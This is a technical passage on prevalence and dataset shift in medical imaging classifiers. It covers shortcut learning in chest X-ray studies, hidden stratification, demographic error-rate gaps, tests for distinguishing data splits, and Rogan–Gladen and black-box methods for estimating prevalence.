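Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave the classic demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. A neural network trained to identify an image's source did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH test images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right, but most other regions also indicated the source.

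The team trained one pneumonia detector on Mount Sinai and NIH images together:

| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana (not used in training) | 0.815 |

The pooled score is far higher than the score at either hospital. The published results imply that about 92% of the pneumonia images in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the other images did. If every pneumonia image is paired with every other image, 74% of the pairs contain a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. Ranking all Mount Sinai images above all NIH images orders these pairs correctly without examining the lungs. Zech and colleagues found that this ranking alone has an AUROC of 0.861. Given its modest scores within each hospital, the detector must have correctly ordered about 98% or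 more of the pairs in that 74% to reach 0.931.

The pooled AUROC of 0.931 was misleading. It made the detector's 0.815 at Indiana look like a failure to generalise, although the detector scored no higher at either of the two hospitals, taken separately, that supplied its training data.

To isolate the role of prevalence, the team built five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall prevalence was always 5%, and only the prevalence at each hospital changed. In the table below, the AUROCs for hospital alone are calculated from these prevalences, and the other AUROCs are the published values.

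| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUROC from hospital alone | Detector, pooled test | Detector, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals have equal prevalence, the pooled and external results agree. As the gap in prevalence widens, the pooled score rises and the score at Indiana falls. The evidence that the gap inflates pooled scores is strong, but the evidence that it harms detection elsewhere is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the confidence intervals for the five detectors overlap.

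Only part of the natural difference in prevalence was due to disease. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports also counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

Testing within one hospital does not remove the problem entirely. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Prevalence was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers. The archive also stored the emergency images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked at the images.

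Later work has applied the same caution to comparisons between patient groups. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers built on nine public networks. AUROC differed significantly between race groups in 40 classifiers when all hospitals were pooled, but in none within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. Pooling may have created some of the differences, since the hospitals had very different shares of each group. Lower statistical power within each hospital is another possible explanation. The median AUROC gap was 0.060 within MIMIC-CXR and 0.059 in the pooled data, so the gap in that hospital was about as large but harder to distinguish from chance.

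### Subclasses hidden within a label

A label such as "pneumothorax" covers cases that look quite different. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subsets of such cases, and show that good average performance can conceal poor results in the subset that matters most.

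Their main example is ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed a published network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so patients who have one are already receiving care, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. In the test set, 80% of pneumothorax images showed a drain. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

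The share of pneumothoraces with drains can change while the prevalence of pneumothorax stays constant, so a team that checked only prevalence would miss the change. If both subclasses are compared with the same healthy images, the AUROC for the label is the average of the two subclass AUROCs, weighted by their shares. It would be 0.91 with drains in 80% of pneumothoraces and 0.80 with drains in 20%, as might happen in an emergency department. The published overall AUROC is lower than 0.91, so the comparisons probably did not all use the same healthy images.

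The logit correction also fails here. Suppose the share of pneumothorax images that show a drain falls from 80% to 20%, and nothing else changes. An image with a drain is now a quarter as likely among pneumothorax cases, so its logit should fall by ln(4) = 1.39, while the logit of an image without a drain should rise by the same amount because such images are now four times as likely among those cases. The prevalence formula leaves both logits unchanged, and no single constant could correct both.

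Sensitivity can also differ between subclasses without any misleading clue such as a drain. In a hip fracture detector with an overall sensitivity of 0.981, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured only 0.900 for subtle fractures, which made up 38 of 643 cases. If subtle fractures made up 30% of cases instead of 6%, overall sensitivity would fall to 0.96, doubling the share of fractures missed.

The most direct way to find such subsets is to have experts label them in the test set, but this works only for subsets that someone has thought of. Reviewing errors revealed the drains, but a reviewer can overlook a rare pattern. A computer can also group images by the features the network extracts from them. In the drain example, this produced a group with many errors and a group with few; 17% of images in the first had drains, compared with 84% in the second. On X-rays of limbs, the method failed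 to separate images with metal implants from the rest.

More recent papers describe the same limits. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), developers' records do not always correspond to the clinically important failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that automatic grouping can be difficult because training encourages networks to discard technical variation between images, so the features may no longer contain the difference that causes the errors.

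### Unequal prevalence between demographic groups

Prevalence can also differ between groups of patients within one test set, which makes it harder to compare how fairly a classifier treats them. In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that chest X-ray models declared ill patients healthy more often if they were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that this result was hard to interpret because of properties of the datasets, including differences in prevalence and label quality between groups. According to The Pathologist, Seyyed-Kalantari's team accepted the point about prevalence but maintained that developers must deal with the biases in the data before clinical use.

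The simplest distortion affects PPV. In the MIMIC-CXR test set used in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones et al., 2023), pleural effusion appears in 27% of White patients' images and 17% of Black patients'. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.84 and a false-positive rate of 0.22 in both groups would have a PPV of 0.59 for White patients and 0.44 for Black patients. Comparing PPVs would therefore show a disparity even though the error rates are the same.

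If a network can infer a patient's group, or something associated with it such as age, the best probabilities it can learn reflect that group's prevalence, so error rates at a shared threshold can also differ between groups for this reason. In the MIMIC-CXR training set, effusion appears in 27% of White patients' images and 16% of Black patients'. This difference alone would lower Black patients' logits by about 0.7 for equally strong evidence of disease. Assuming normally distributed scores, as in the earlier examples, that would reduce the false-positive rate from 0.22 to about 0.12 and the sensitivity from 0.84 to about 0.73, without changing the AUROC within each group. Black patients' measured false-positive rate was 0.15 and their sensitivity was 0.79, a smaller change in the same direction. Milder disease or different labelling could produce the same pattern, so the calculation shows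 only that prevalence is a plausible cause.

Glocker and colleagues tried to remove the differences between groups from the test set. They drew images at random, with replacement, until the race groups were equal in size and similar in age and prevalence. The table gives the false-positive rates before and after this resampling. For the label "no finding", a false positive is an ill patient whom the model classifies as healthy.

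| Label and dataset | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.20 |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | 0.19 → 0.20 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.25 → 0.21 |
| Effusion, CheXpert | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.18 |
| Effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 0.22 → 0.22 | 0.20 → 0.22 | 0.15 → 0.16 |

After resampling, the gaps for "no finding" disappear in CheXpert and mostly disappear in MIMIC-CXR. Much of the gap for effusion remains, and in CheXpert the AUROC for Black patients is also slightly lower than for the other groups. The team concluded that the composition of the test set explained most of the disparity for "no finding" but not the one for effusion.

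Matching prevalence probably contributed little to this result, because on its own it leaves false-positive rates unchanged on average. Matching age can change them because it alters the mix of ages within each class. Black patients in both test sets were younger on average, and the model's features placed younger patients closer to "no finding".

Resampling also cannot correct wrong labels, as Glocker and colleagues acknowledge, so if doctors systematically miss a disease in one group, the resampled set contains the same mistakes. Drawing the same images repeatedly makes the results look more certain than they are. For Black patients in CheXpert, the 95% interval for sensitivity to "no finding" narrowed from 0.80–0.88 to 0.80–0.82 after resampling, although both intervals are based on the same 312 positive images. With that many independent images, the interval should be about 0.09 wide.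 Matching groups by age helps explain a disparity, but it does not prevent wrong results for patients, because the age difference still exists in the clinic.

Glocker's team also swapped the training sets and found similar gaps. A model trained on CheXpert had the same false-positive rate of 0.25 for "no finding" in Black MIMIC-CXR patients as one trained on MIMIC-CXR. The team took this as a sign that the test sets caused the gaps. But in both datasets, "no finding" is more common and effusion less common among Black patients than among White patients. Models trained on either dataset could have learned the same offsets, so the swap does not rule out the training data as the cause.

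Researchers have also studied whether the models use group membership at all. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that disease models' features contain considerable information about age, sex and race, and links this to unequal performance. But the presence of that information is weak evidence that the models use it, because Glocker's team could predict race about as well from the features of a network trained only on everyday photographs as from those of a disease model. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* therefore examines whether fairness measures vary with how strongly a model encodes group membership.

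The gaps in error rates have persisted more than the first results of resampling suggested. Lotfinia and colleagues set one threshold per classifier, aiming for a sensitivity of 0.80. The false-positive rate then differed significantly between race groups in 107 of the 117 classifiers in MIMIC-CXR and in 54 in CheXpert, by a median of 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 images without the finding, respectively. When they compared only patients from the same hospital, in the same age band and with the same X-ray view, the difference was still significant in 88 classifiers. They recommend examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model.

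Setting separate thresholds for different groups requires choosing which measure to equalize. For effusion in MIMIC-CXR, the measured error rates give a PPV of about 0.59 for White patients and 0.52 for Black patients. Adjusting the threshold to equalize the error rates would widen that gap, with PPVs of roughly 0.59 and 0.44.

Resampling is still used. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) rebalances its test set before comparing AUROCs, to attribute differences to the model instead of to prevalence. But prevalence does not affect the AUROC within a single group, and groups in a balanced set can still differ in severity or labelling.

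### Which formulas still apply

Bayes' rule holds in any population when every quantity in it comes from that population. Errors can arise when sensitivity, specificity or likelihood ratios come from a different one. In several of these cases, a pure prevalence shift may still describe the change within a smaller unit fairly well, such as within one hospital or one subclass, and the formulas then work at that level.

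| Complication | What fails | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Different severity or different healthy patients | Sensitivity, specificity, AUROC and the logit correction carried over from the old population | The PPV formula, with sensitivity and specificity measured in the new population |
| Hospitals with different prevalences pooled together | The pooled AUROC as a measure of how well the model detects disease; one logit correction for all hospitals | AUROC within each hospital, and a separate logit correction for each, if only its class shares change |
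| A new mix of hidden subclasses | All scores for the label as a whole, even at constant prevalence | Sensitivity and AUROC for each subclass, reweighted by the new shares, if the healthy images stay alike |
| Unequal prevalence between demographic groups | The inference that unequal PPVs mean unequal error rates, or that equal AUROCs mean equal error rates | The PPV formula for each group, with that group's own prevalence and error rates |

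## Testing whether two splits differ, and in what way

When both splits have labels, a team can check the two conditions for a pure prevalence shift separately. Class counts show whether P(Y) differs, and comparing the images within each class shows whether P(X | Y) does. If the new split has no labels, the team has to estimate its prevalence first, and a change in P(X | Y) can distort that estimate.

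### Comparing class counts

If k of n images are positive, the measured prevalence is p = k/n. Wilson's interval gives the range of true prevalences that fit the count:

(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(n × p × (1 − p) + z²/4)

At 95% confidence (z = 1.96), the interval for the CheXpert validation set, which has eight pneumonia images among 234, is 1.7% to 6.6%. It excludes only one of the three possible training prevalences, the 10.8% that results from counting uncertain labels as positive. The odds at the two ends of the interval differ by a factor of four, so eight positive images are also too few to give a reliable logit correction.

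A test on a small split can easily miss a large difference in prevalence. Suppose the training prevalence is 3%. A validation split of 234 images with the same prevalence would contain seven positives on average, and it would need about 13 or more for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. For an 80% chance of seeing that many, the true validation prevalence would have to be about 6.7%, more than twice the training prevalence. With 1,000 images, a prevalence of about 4.6% would be enough, and with 10,000, about 3.5%.

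In very large splits, by contrast, even a small difference in prevalence can be statistically significant. Prevalences of 2.0% and 2.2% in two splits of 50,000 images each differ significantly, although the correct logits differ by only 0.1. The size of the difference and its confidence interval are therefore more useful than a p-value. All these calculations assume that images are independent, so a team with several images per patient should count patients or widen the interval.

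### Training a classifier to recognise the split

To compare the images themselves, a team can train a partition classifier, a program that predicts which split an image came from. If both splits are random samples of the same population, no program can do this better than chance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Take the same number of images from each split and label every image with its split.
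2. Shuffle the images and set some of them aside.
3. Train a two-class classifier on the rest.
4. Measure its accuracy on the images set aside.
5. Compare the result with guessing, which has a mean accuracy of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 / (2√m) on m images.

With 200 images set aside, the standard deviation is 0.035, so an accuracy above about 0.56 is significant at the 5% level. Detecting subtler differences takes more images. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, the paper's formula gives the test a 41% chance of detecting the difference with 200 images, 79% with 600 and 94% with 1,000. *Synthesis parameter effect detection using quantitative representations and high dimensional distribution distances* (2023) uses a stricter standard, which requires that the Wilson interval around the accuracy not overlap the one around chance. That takes about 1,530 images at 55% accuracy and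 380 at 60%.

*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that this kind of test works poorly on small datasets because images used for training cannot also be used for testing, and that accuracy changes only in steps, which further reduces power. Cross-validation helps with the first problem by holding out every image once, and an AUC avoids the steps by using the full ranking. However, cross-validated predictions are not independent, so the team should find the chance level by shuffling the split labels and repeating the analysis.

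A partition classifier may detect a difference that is irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as a new typeface in the corner of the image, or miss one that matters. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the images it assigns to a split most confidently to see how the two samples differ.

### Repeating the test within each class

A difference in prevalence also makes two splits distinguishable, since a diseased image is more likely to come from the split with more disease. In a pure prevalence shift, an image contains no information about its split beyond its label, so the AUC of a partition classifier cannot exceed 0.5 plus half the difference in prevalence, apart from sampling noise. For prevalences of 50% and 1%, the limit is 0.745. A clearly higher AUC means that images of the same class also differ between the splits.

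Running the partition classifier separately on diseased and healthy images is more sensitive. If the splits differ only in prevalence, the classifier should perform at chance within each class, however large the difference.

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, turn this into a formal test called DetectShift. They measure differences by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and has a convenient property:

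total difference = difference in class shares + average difference within the classes

The average weights each class by its share of the new data. To test the within-class term, DetectShift repeatedly shuffles the split labels among images of the same class and counts how often the shuffled data give a difference as large as the real one. This keeps the class counts of both splits fixed, so a difference in prevalence alone does not cause extra false alarms.

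The team tested DetectShift on everyday images. In one experiment, they divided two photograph collections so that the class shares differed but the images within each class were random samples. DetectShift detected the change in class shares and, correctly, no change within the classes. In another experiment, they kept the class shares similar but gradually mixed in handwritten digits from a second source. DetectShift then detected a change within the classes but none in the class shares.

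Both splits must use the same labelling procedure, because a difference in labelling like the one in CheXpert can make the within-class test positive even when the patients and scanners are the same.

### The Kermany pneumonia images

The Kermany collection contains 5,856 chest X-rays of children aged one to five from a hospital in Guangzhou. *Pneumonia Detection on chest X-ray images Using Ensemble of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) lists the class counts, from which the prevalences follow:

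| Official split | Normal | Pneumonia | Prevalence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,341 | 3,875 | 74.3% (73.1–75.5%) |
| Validation | 8 | 8 | 50% (28–72%) |
| Test | 234 | 390 | 62.5% (58.6–66.2%) |

Some teams add the 16 validation images to the training data. *Ensemble Federated Learning* (2023), for example, describes the collection as 5,232 training and 624 test images. The validation split has exactly eight images per class, which suggests that someone chose them by class. The interval for this split assumes random sampling, so it has little meaning.

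Prevalence is 11.8 percentage points lower in the test set than in the training set, a difference of almost six standard errors. This standard error is too small because it treats repeated images of the same child as independent. But even if the effective sample size were only a quarter of the number of images, the difference would still be nearly three standard errors. If prevalence were the only difference between the sets, the shift would be mild, lowering each correct logit by 0.55.

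Vangala and colleagues tested whether anything else had changed. They removed exact duplicates (26 from the training set and six from the test set), then split the remaining training images into 4,420 for training and 770 for validation, with no patients in common. Their partition classifier was a logistic regression on features from a standard pretrained network, with five-fold cross-validation. The balanced accuracies in the table are converted from a distance measure in the paper.

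| Comparison | Partition AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training pool and test set, all images | 0.697 | |
| The same with shuffled split labels | 0.503 | |
| Training pool and test set, normal images | 0.898 | 0.81 |
| Training pool and test set, pneumonia images | 0.664 | 0.60 |
| The team's own training and validation splits | 0.542 | 0.53 |

The difference in prevalence could account for an AUC of at most 0.56, so the overall result of 0.697 indicates that the images themselves also differ. The results by class show that the normal images differ most. The formula from Maia Polo and colleagues allows a rough comparison between the change in class shares and the change within the classes. The change in class shares is a KL divergence of about 0.03. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the balanced accuracies gives a minimum of about 0.33 for the change within the classes, roughly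 ten times as much.

Repeated patients and copied images are unlikely to explain the difference. A partition classifier can gain an advantage by recognising children whose images appear in several folds, but that would also raise the AUC for the team's own splits, which was only 0.542. No test image had a near-duplicate in the training pool at the team's main similarity threshold. The published data do not include enough information about how the hospital took the images, or how the curators selected them, to identify the source of the difference.

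Vangala and colleagues trained a program to predict pneumonia without using pixels, from file properties such as image dimensions, file size and JPEG compression settings. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 in cross-validation within the training pool but 0.496, no better than chance, on the official test set. The normal and pneumonia images in the training pool must therefore have differed systematically in storage or processing, in a way that does not carry over to the test set. If the normal test files resembled the pneumonia files in the training pool, the program would have called almost every test file pneumonia and scored about 0.496, but other combinations of errors would give the same score.

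This makes it risky to pool the images and divide them again at random, because the clues then work in the new test set too. The paper acknowledges that its finding does not prove that an image classifier uses the same clues. Two earlier studies that pooled and redivided the images reported accuracies of 0.937 and 0.988. The network with the highest AUROC in Vangala and colleagues' comparison had an accuracy of 0.858 on the untouched official test set. The models and training also differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of the shortcut alone.

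### What the Kermany thresholds reveal

Vangala and colleagues trained nine image classifiers and compared several ways of setting the threshold. The table gives the average balanced accuracy on the official test set.

| Threshold | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Youden's index on the team's validation split | 0.787 |
| Matched to an assumed test prevalence | 0.863 |
| Best possible, chosen with the test labels | 0.870 |

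A Youden threshold should remain optimal when only prevalence changes, so the second value should have been close to the last. Choosing a threshold on the test labels always raises balanced accuracy a little by chance, but the standard error of balanced accuracy on this test set is less than 0.02, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.083.

With the Youden threshold, the classifiers flagged an average of 97% of the pneumonia images but also 40% of the normal ones, or about 10 misses among 390 pneumonia images and 93 false alarms among 234 normal ones. The normal test images score too high for a threshold chosen on the training pool, and they are also the images that the partition classifier identifies most easily. The threshold therefore probably failed because the normal images changed.

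The calibration results support this diagnosis. Temperature scaling on the validation split reduced the average expected calibration error on the test set only from 0.172 to 0.169, and the error increased in 9 of 26 runs. A logit shift of 0.55 changes no probability by more than 0.14, so if the classifiers were well calibrated on the validation split, the change in prevalence cannot explain an error of 0.17.

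The matched threshold flags a share of the test images equal to the assumed prevalence. The paper calls this prevalence the "target prior", which suggests it is the test set's own 62.5%. The results fit this reading, because the Youden thresholds already flagged about 76% of the test images, so matching to the training prevalence of 74% would have changed little.

A classifier that flags exactly as many images as are diseased has equal numbers of misses and false alarms. At 62.5% prevalence, a balanced accuracy of 0.863 corresponds to about 40 of each. The matched threshold therefore adds about 30 misses and avoids about 53 false alarms compared with the Youden threshold. It helps because it is higher and so flags fewer of the normal images that score too high, which would have helped even if prevalence had stayed the same.

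Matching the flagged share to prevalence can do harm when only prevalence has shifted. At 1% prevalence, the earlier classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 flags 10.8% of images at its Youden threshold. If its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, raising the threshold until it flags only 1% would reduce sensitivity to about 0.50 and balanced accuracy to about 0.75. Vangala and colleagues do not recommend matching as a general rule because it depends on a credible outside estimate of prevalence.

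### Identifying a shift without labels

Hospitals often need to check a model before new images have labels, and a biopsy result can take weeks. A framework by Roschewitz and colleagues, first posted in 2024 and published in 2025, compares the new images with a labelled reference set that represents the model's validation data. It is designed to identify whether there is a prevalence shift, an image shift (a change in scanners, hospitals or patients, which the paper calls covariate shift), or both. The published version also corrects the earlier slip in the definition of prevalence shift.

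The framework combines two tests. The output test compares the classifier's predicted probabilities in the two datasets, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. *Failing Loudly* (2018) explains why this can detect a pure prevalence shift. When class shares change, the distribution of the classifier's predictions must change too, provided its confusion matrix is invertible. A two-class classifier meets this condition if it does better or worse than guessing.

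The feature test compares the images more directly. A neural network called an encoder summarises each image in both datasets as a list of numbers. The test uses these numbers to measure whether images from the same dataset are more alike, on average, than images from different datasets. It assesses significance by randomly reshuffling the images between the datasets and repeating the measurement.

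The framework applies these tests in five steps:

1. Run both tests on the reference set and the new images. Two classes give three p-values, and at least one must be below 0.05/3 for the framework to report a shift.
2. Estimate the prevalence of the new images from the classifier's outputs.
3. Remove reference images at random until the reference set has the estimated prevalence.
4. Repeat the feature test. If the features no longer differ, report a prevalence shift.
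5. If they still differ, repeat the output test. If the outputs differed before step 3 but no longer do, report a mixed shift. Otherwise, report an image shift.

Neither test is enough by itself. Roschewitz and colleagues give these detection rates for 1,000 new images from PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays:

| Change in the new images | Output test | Feature test |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia prevalence from 4% to 20% | 100% | 65% |
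| Share of women from 51% to 25% | 5% | 100% |
| Share of images from one of two scanners from 42% to 25% | 75% | 100% |

The output test detected the change in women 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. This may not matter much for monitoring, because a change that doesn't affect the classifier's outputs may not affect its accuracy either. Combining the tests gave an average detection rate of nearly 100%.

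The best encoders for detecting differences between splits were trained on unlabelled images, and one trained this way on everyday photographs was sometimes better than one trained on the relevant type of medical image. Encoders trained on labelled data missed some changes in the share of women even with large test sets, probably because they mainly keep the information needed for their original task.

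### How often the framework is right

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis of AI performance* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the paper, reports results on four datasets: PadChest; RSNA, a set of ChestX-ray14 images that radiologists relabelled for pneumonia; and the EMBED mammograms and RETINA photographs that the team also used in its calibration study. The team created shifts by resampling each dataset 200 times per setting, so it knew which shift was present.

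| Shift | Data | New images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Average of all four | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | Average of all four | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or source | Average of PadChest, EMBED and RETINA | 500 (EMBED: 1,000) | 89% |
| Sex and prevalence | RSNA | 1,000 | 97% |
| Sex and prevalence | PadChest | 1,000 | 75% |
| Scanner or source, and prevalence | RETINA | 1,000 | 100% |
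| Scanner or source, and prevalence | EMBED | 1,000 | 79% |
| Scanner or source, and prevalence | PadChest | 1,000 | 77% |

With 500 images, the averages in the published version, which leaves out RSNA, are 91% for prevalence shifts, 87% for image shifts and 75% for mixed shifts. Mixed shifts are the hardest to identify in both versions, and in PadChest the framework misidentified about a quarter of them even with 1,000 images.

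Step 3 may contribute to these errors. The PadChest reference set has 2,000 images, of which about 80 show pneumonia. Matching an estimated prevalence of 20% leaves only 400 images. A smaller reference set makes any remaining difference harder to detect, and step 4 treats an undetected difference as no difference. Some mixed shifts could therefore be misclassified as pure prevalence shifts.

The prevalence estimate in step 2 has a more basic problem: it assumes that the images within each class have not changed. A reviewer of the published paper objected that, without labels, a change in the model's outputs could reflect either different class proportions or poor generalisation. Roschewitz and colleagues agreed in their reply that outputs alone cannot identify the type of shift, which is why the framework also compares features. Comparing features answers the objection for step 4, but step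 5 still depends on the outputs and the estimated prevalence.

The Kermany images show how the outputs can mislead, although nobody appears to have run the framework on them. Pneumonia was 12 percentage points less common in the test set, but the normal images there scored higher. At the Youden threshold, the classifiers flagged about 76% of the test images, and about 74% of the validation images if they separated the classes well on that split. Those shares alone would suggest that prevalence had hardly changed.

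The false alarm rate was close to the intended 5% on most of the data but somewhat higher on EMBED, an imbalanced dataset whose small random samples differed by chance. Even at 5%, a hospital that checked once a week would get two or three false alarms a year, and the framework would assign a type of shift to each.

The simulated shifts are also simpler than many real ones. Resampling by label produces a pure prevalence shift, and the image shifts only change the mix of scanners, collections or sexes already in the data. The experiments did not include a change in disease severity or a scanner absent from the reference data. When the framework detects an image shift, it does not distinguish new equipment from new patients, which would need different responses. Records of age, sex and scanner can help, but only for the attributes a hospital collects.

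Identifying the type of shift is useful only if it leads to a better correction. In the extended paper's PadChest experiment, an automatic prevalence correction estimated the new prevalence accurately and restored calibration when only prevalence changed, from 3% to 20%. When the share of images from one scanner increased instead, from about 40% to 90%, the same correction made calibration much worse. It also failed when both changed. The experiment applied the correction in all three cases, so it did not measure how much a hospital would gain by using the framework to decide when to apply it.

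Labelling a small random sample of the new images would remove much of the uncertainty about prevalence. If 20 of 100 images show pneumonia, the 95% interval runs from 13% to 29%. This excludes the original 4% in PadChest without assuming anything about the images' appearance. The team could also run a partition classifier within each class. Roschewitz and colleagues rejected partition classifiers because each new batch needs its own, but a logistic regression on ready-made features, as in the Kermany study, takes little computing time. However, with only 20 diseased images, the classifier would detect only large changes in how the disease looks.

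## Estimating the prevalence of unlabelled images

A hospital that adopts a classifier rarely has labels for its new images, but it can estimate prevalence from the classifier's outputs on them. Machine learning researchers call this task quantification. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) divides it into removing the bias that comes from the training prevalence and measuring the uncertainty of the result. The methods below all assume a pure prevalence shift.

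### Why counting flags gives the wrong answer

A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 flags 18% of images when 10% of patients are diseased, and 10.8% when 1% are. The flagged share falls by less than half when prevalence falls tenfold, because false alarms from healthy patients make up half of the flags at 10% prevalence and most of them at 1%. The flagged share equals the prevalence only when misses and false alarms are equal in number, which happens at 50% prevalence for this classifier.

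Counting flagged patients can also underestimate prevalence. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on data with a prevalence of 0.1%. It flags about 0.1% of patients for several months, then 5% in January. If its sensitivity is 0.50 and its false-positive rate is 0.0005, misses and false alarms cancel out at 0.1% prevalence, so the flagged share matches the prevalence. In January, misses outnumber false alarms, and a flagged share of 5% means that about 10% of patients have pneumonia.

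### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The earlier formula for the flagged share q, with sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence π, rearranges to

q = (1 − Sp) + π × (Se + Sp − 1)

The first term is the share that the classifier would flag if nobody were ill. Subtracting it and dividing by the factor that multiplies π gives the prevalence:

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 and the classifier flags 18% of images, the estimated prevalence is (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 10%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and Lipton and colleagues trace the idea to a 1966 paper on screening tests.

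The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because such a classifier flags diseased and healthy patients equally often. It can also give impossible estimates, which are negative if the flagged share is below the false-positive rate and above 100% if it exceeds the sensitivity. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the assumed sensitivity and specificity are then incompatible with the observed share. Chance can also produce impossible estimates in a small sample. At a true prevalence of 1%, about one in five samples of 1,000 images would give a negative estimate for this classifier.

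### How precise the estimate is

If a team knows sensitivity and specificity exactly and has n unlabelled images, the standard error of the estimate is

√(q × (1 − q) / n) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For 1,000 images with 18% flagged, the standard error is 0.0121 / 0.80 = 0.015, so the 95% interval around the estimated prevalence of 10% runs from about 7% to 13%. Labelling 390 random images would give the same precision. At 1% prevalence, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points, which is larger than the prevalence itself, and labelling 66 random images would match that precision.

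In practice, a team has to measure sensitivity and specificity on labelled data, which adds two terms to the variance. With m diseased and r healthy validation images, the terms are

Se × (1 − Se) × π² / (m × (Se + Sp − 1)²) and Sp × (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)² / (r × (Se + Sp − 1)²)

With 100 validation images of each class, the standard error in the 10% example rises from 1.5 to 3.7 points. Nearly all of the increase comes from error in the estimated specificity, which applies to the 90% of patients who are healthy. With unlimited unlabelled images, the standard error would still be 3.4 points. Gastwirth (1987), in *The Statistical Precision of Medical Screening Procedures*, recommends moderately large samples for measuring the accuracy of tests meant for low-prevalence populations.

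Edwards and colleagues give a real example with rapid HIV tests. Of 225 pregnant women, 12 tested positive (5.3%). A separate study had found a sensitivity of 0.941 in 221 infected women and a specificity of 0.969 in only 32 uninfected women. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which is based on those 32 women. Instead of the formula, a team can use a bootstrap that resamples both the new data and the validation data.

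### Several classes

With more than two classes, a confusion matrix replaces sensitivity and specificity. It contains the share of each true class that the classifier assigns to each predicted class. Here is an invented example for skin lesions:

| Predicted class | Truly healthy | Truly benign lesion | Truly cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Benign lesion | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
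| Cancer | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

If the true shares are 80%, 15% and 5%, the classifier calls 0.02 × 80% + 0.10 × 15% + 0.80 × 5% = 7.1% of images cancer. It calls 17.65% benign and 75.25% healthy. Each row gives one equation of this kind, with the three true shares as unknowns:

predicted shares = confusion matrix × true shares

Multiplying the predicted shares by the inverse of the matrix recovers 80%, 15% and 5%. With two classes, this is the Rogan–Gladen formula. Lipton and colleagues call the general method black box shift estimation, because it needs only the classifier's outputs. They prove that the estimate converges on the true shares as the labelled and unlabelled samples grow, even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated, under three conditions:

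- The images within each class have the same distribution in both datasets.
- Every class in the new data also occurs in the labelled data.
- The confusion matrix has an inverse.

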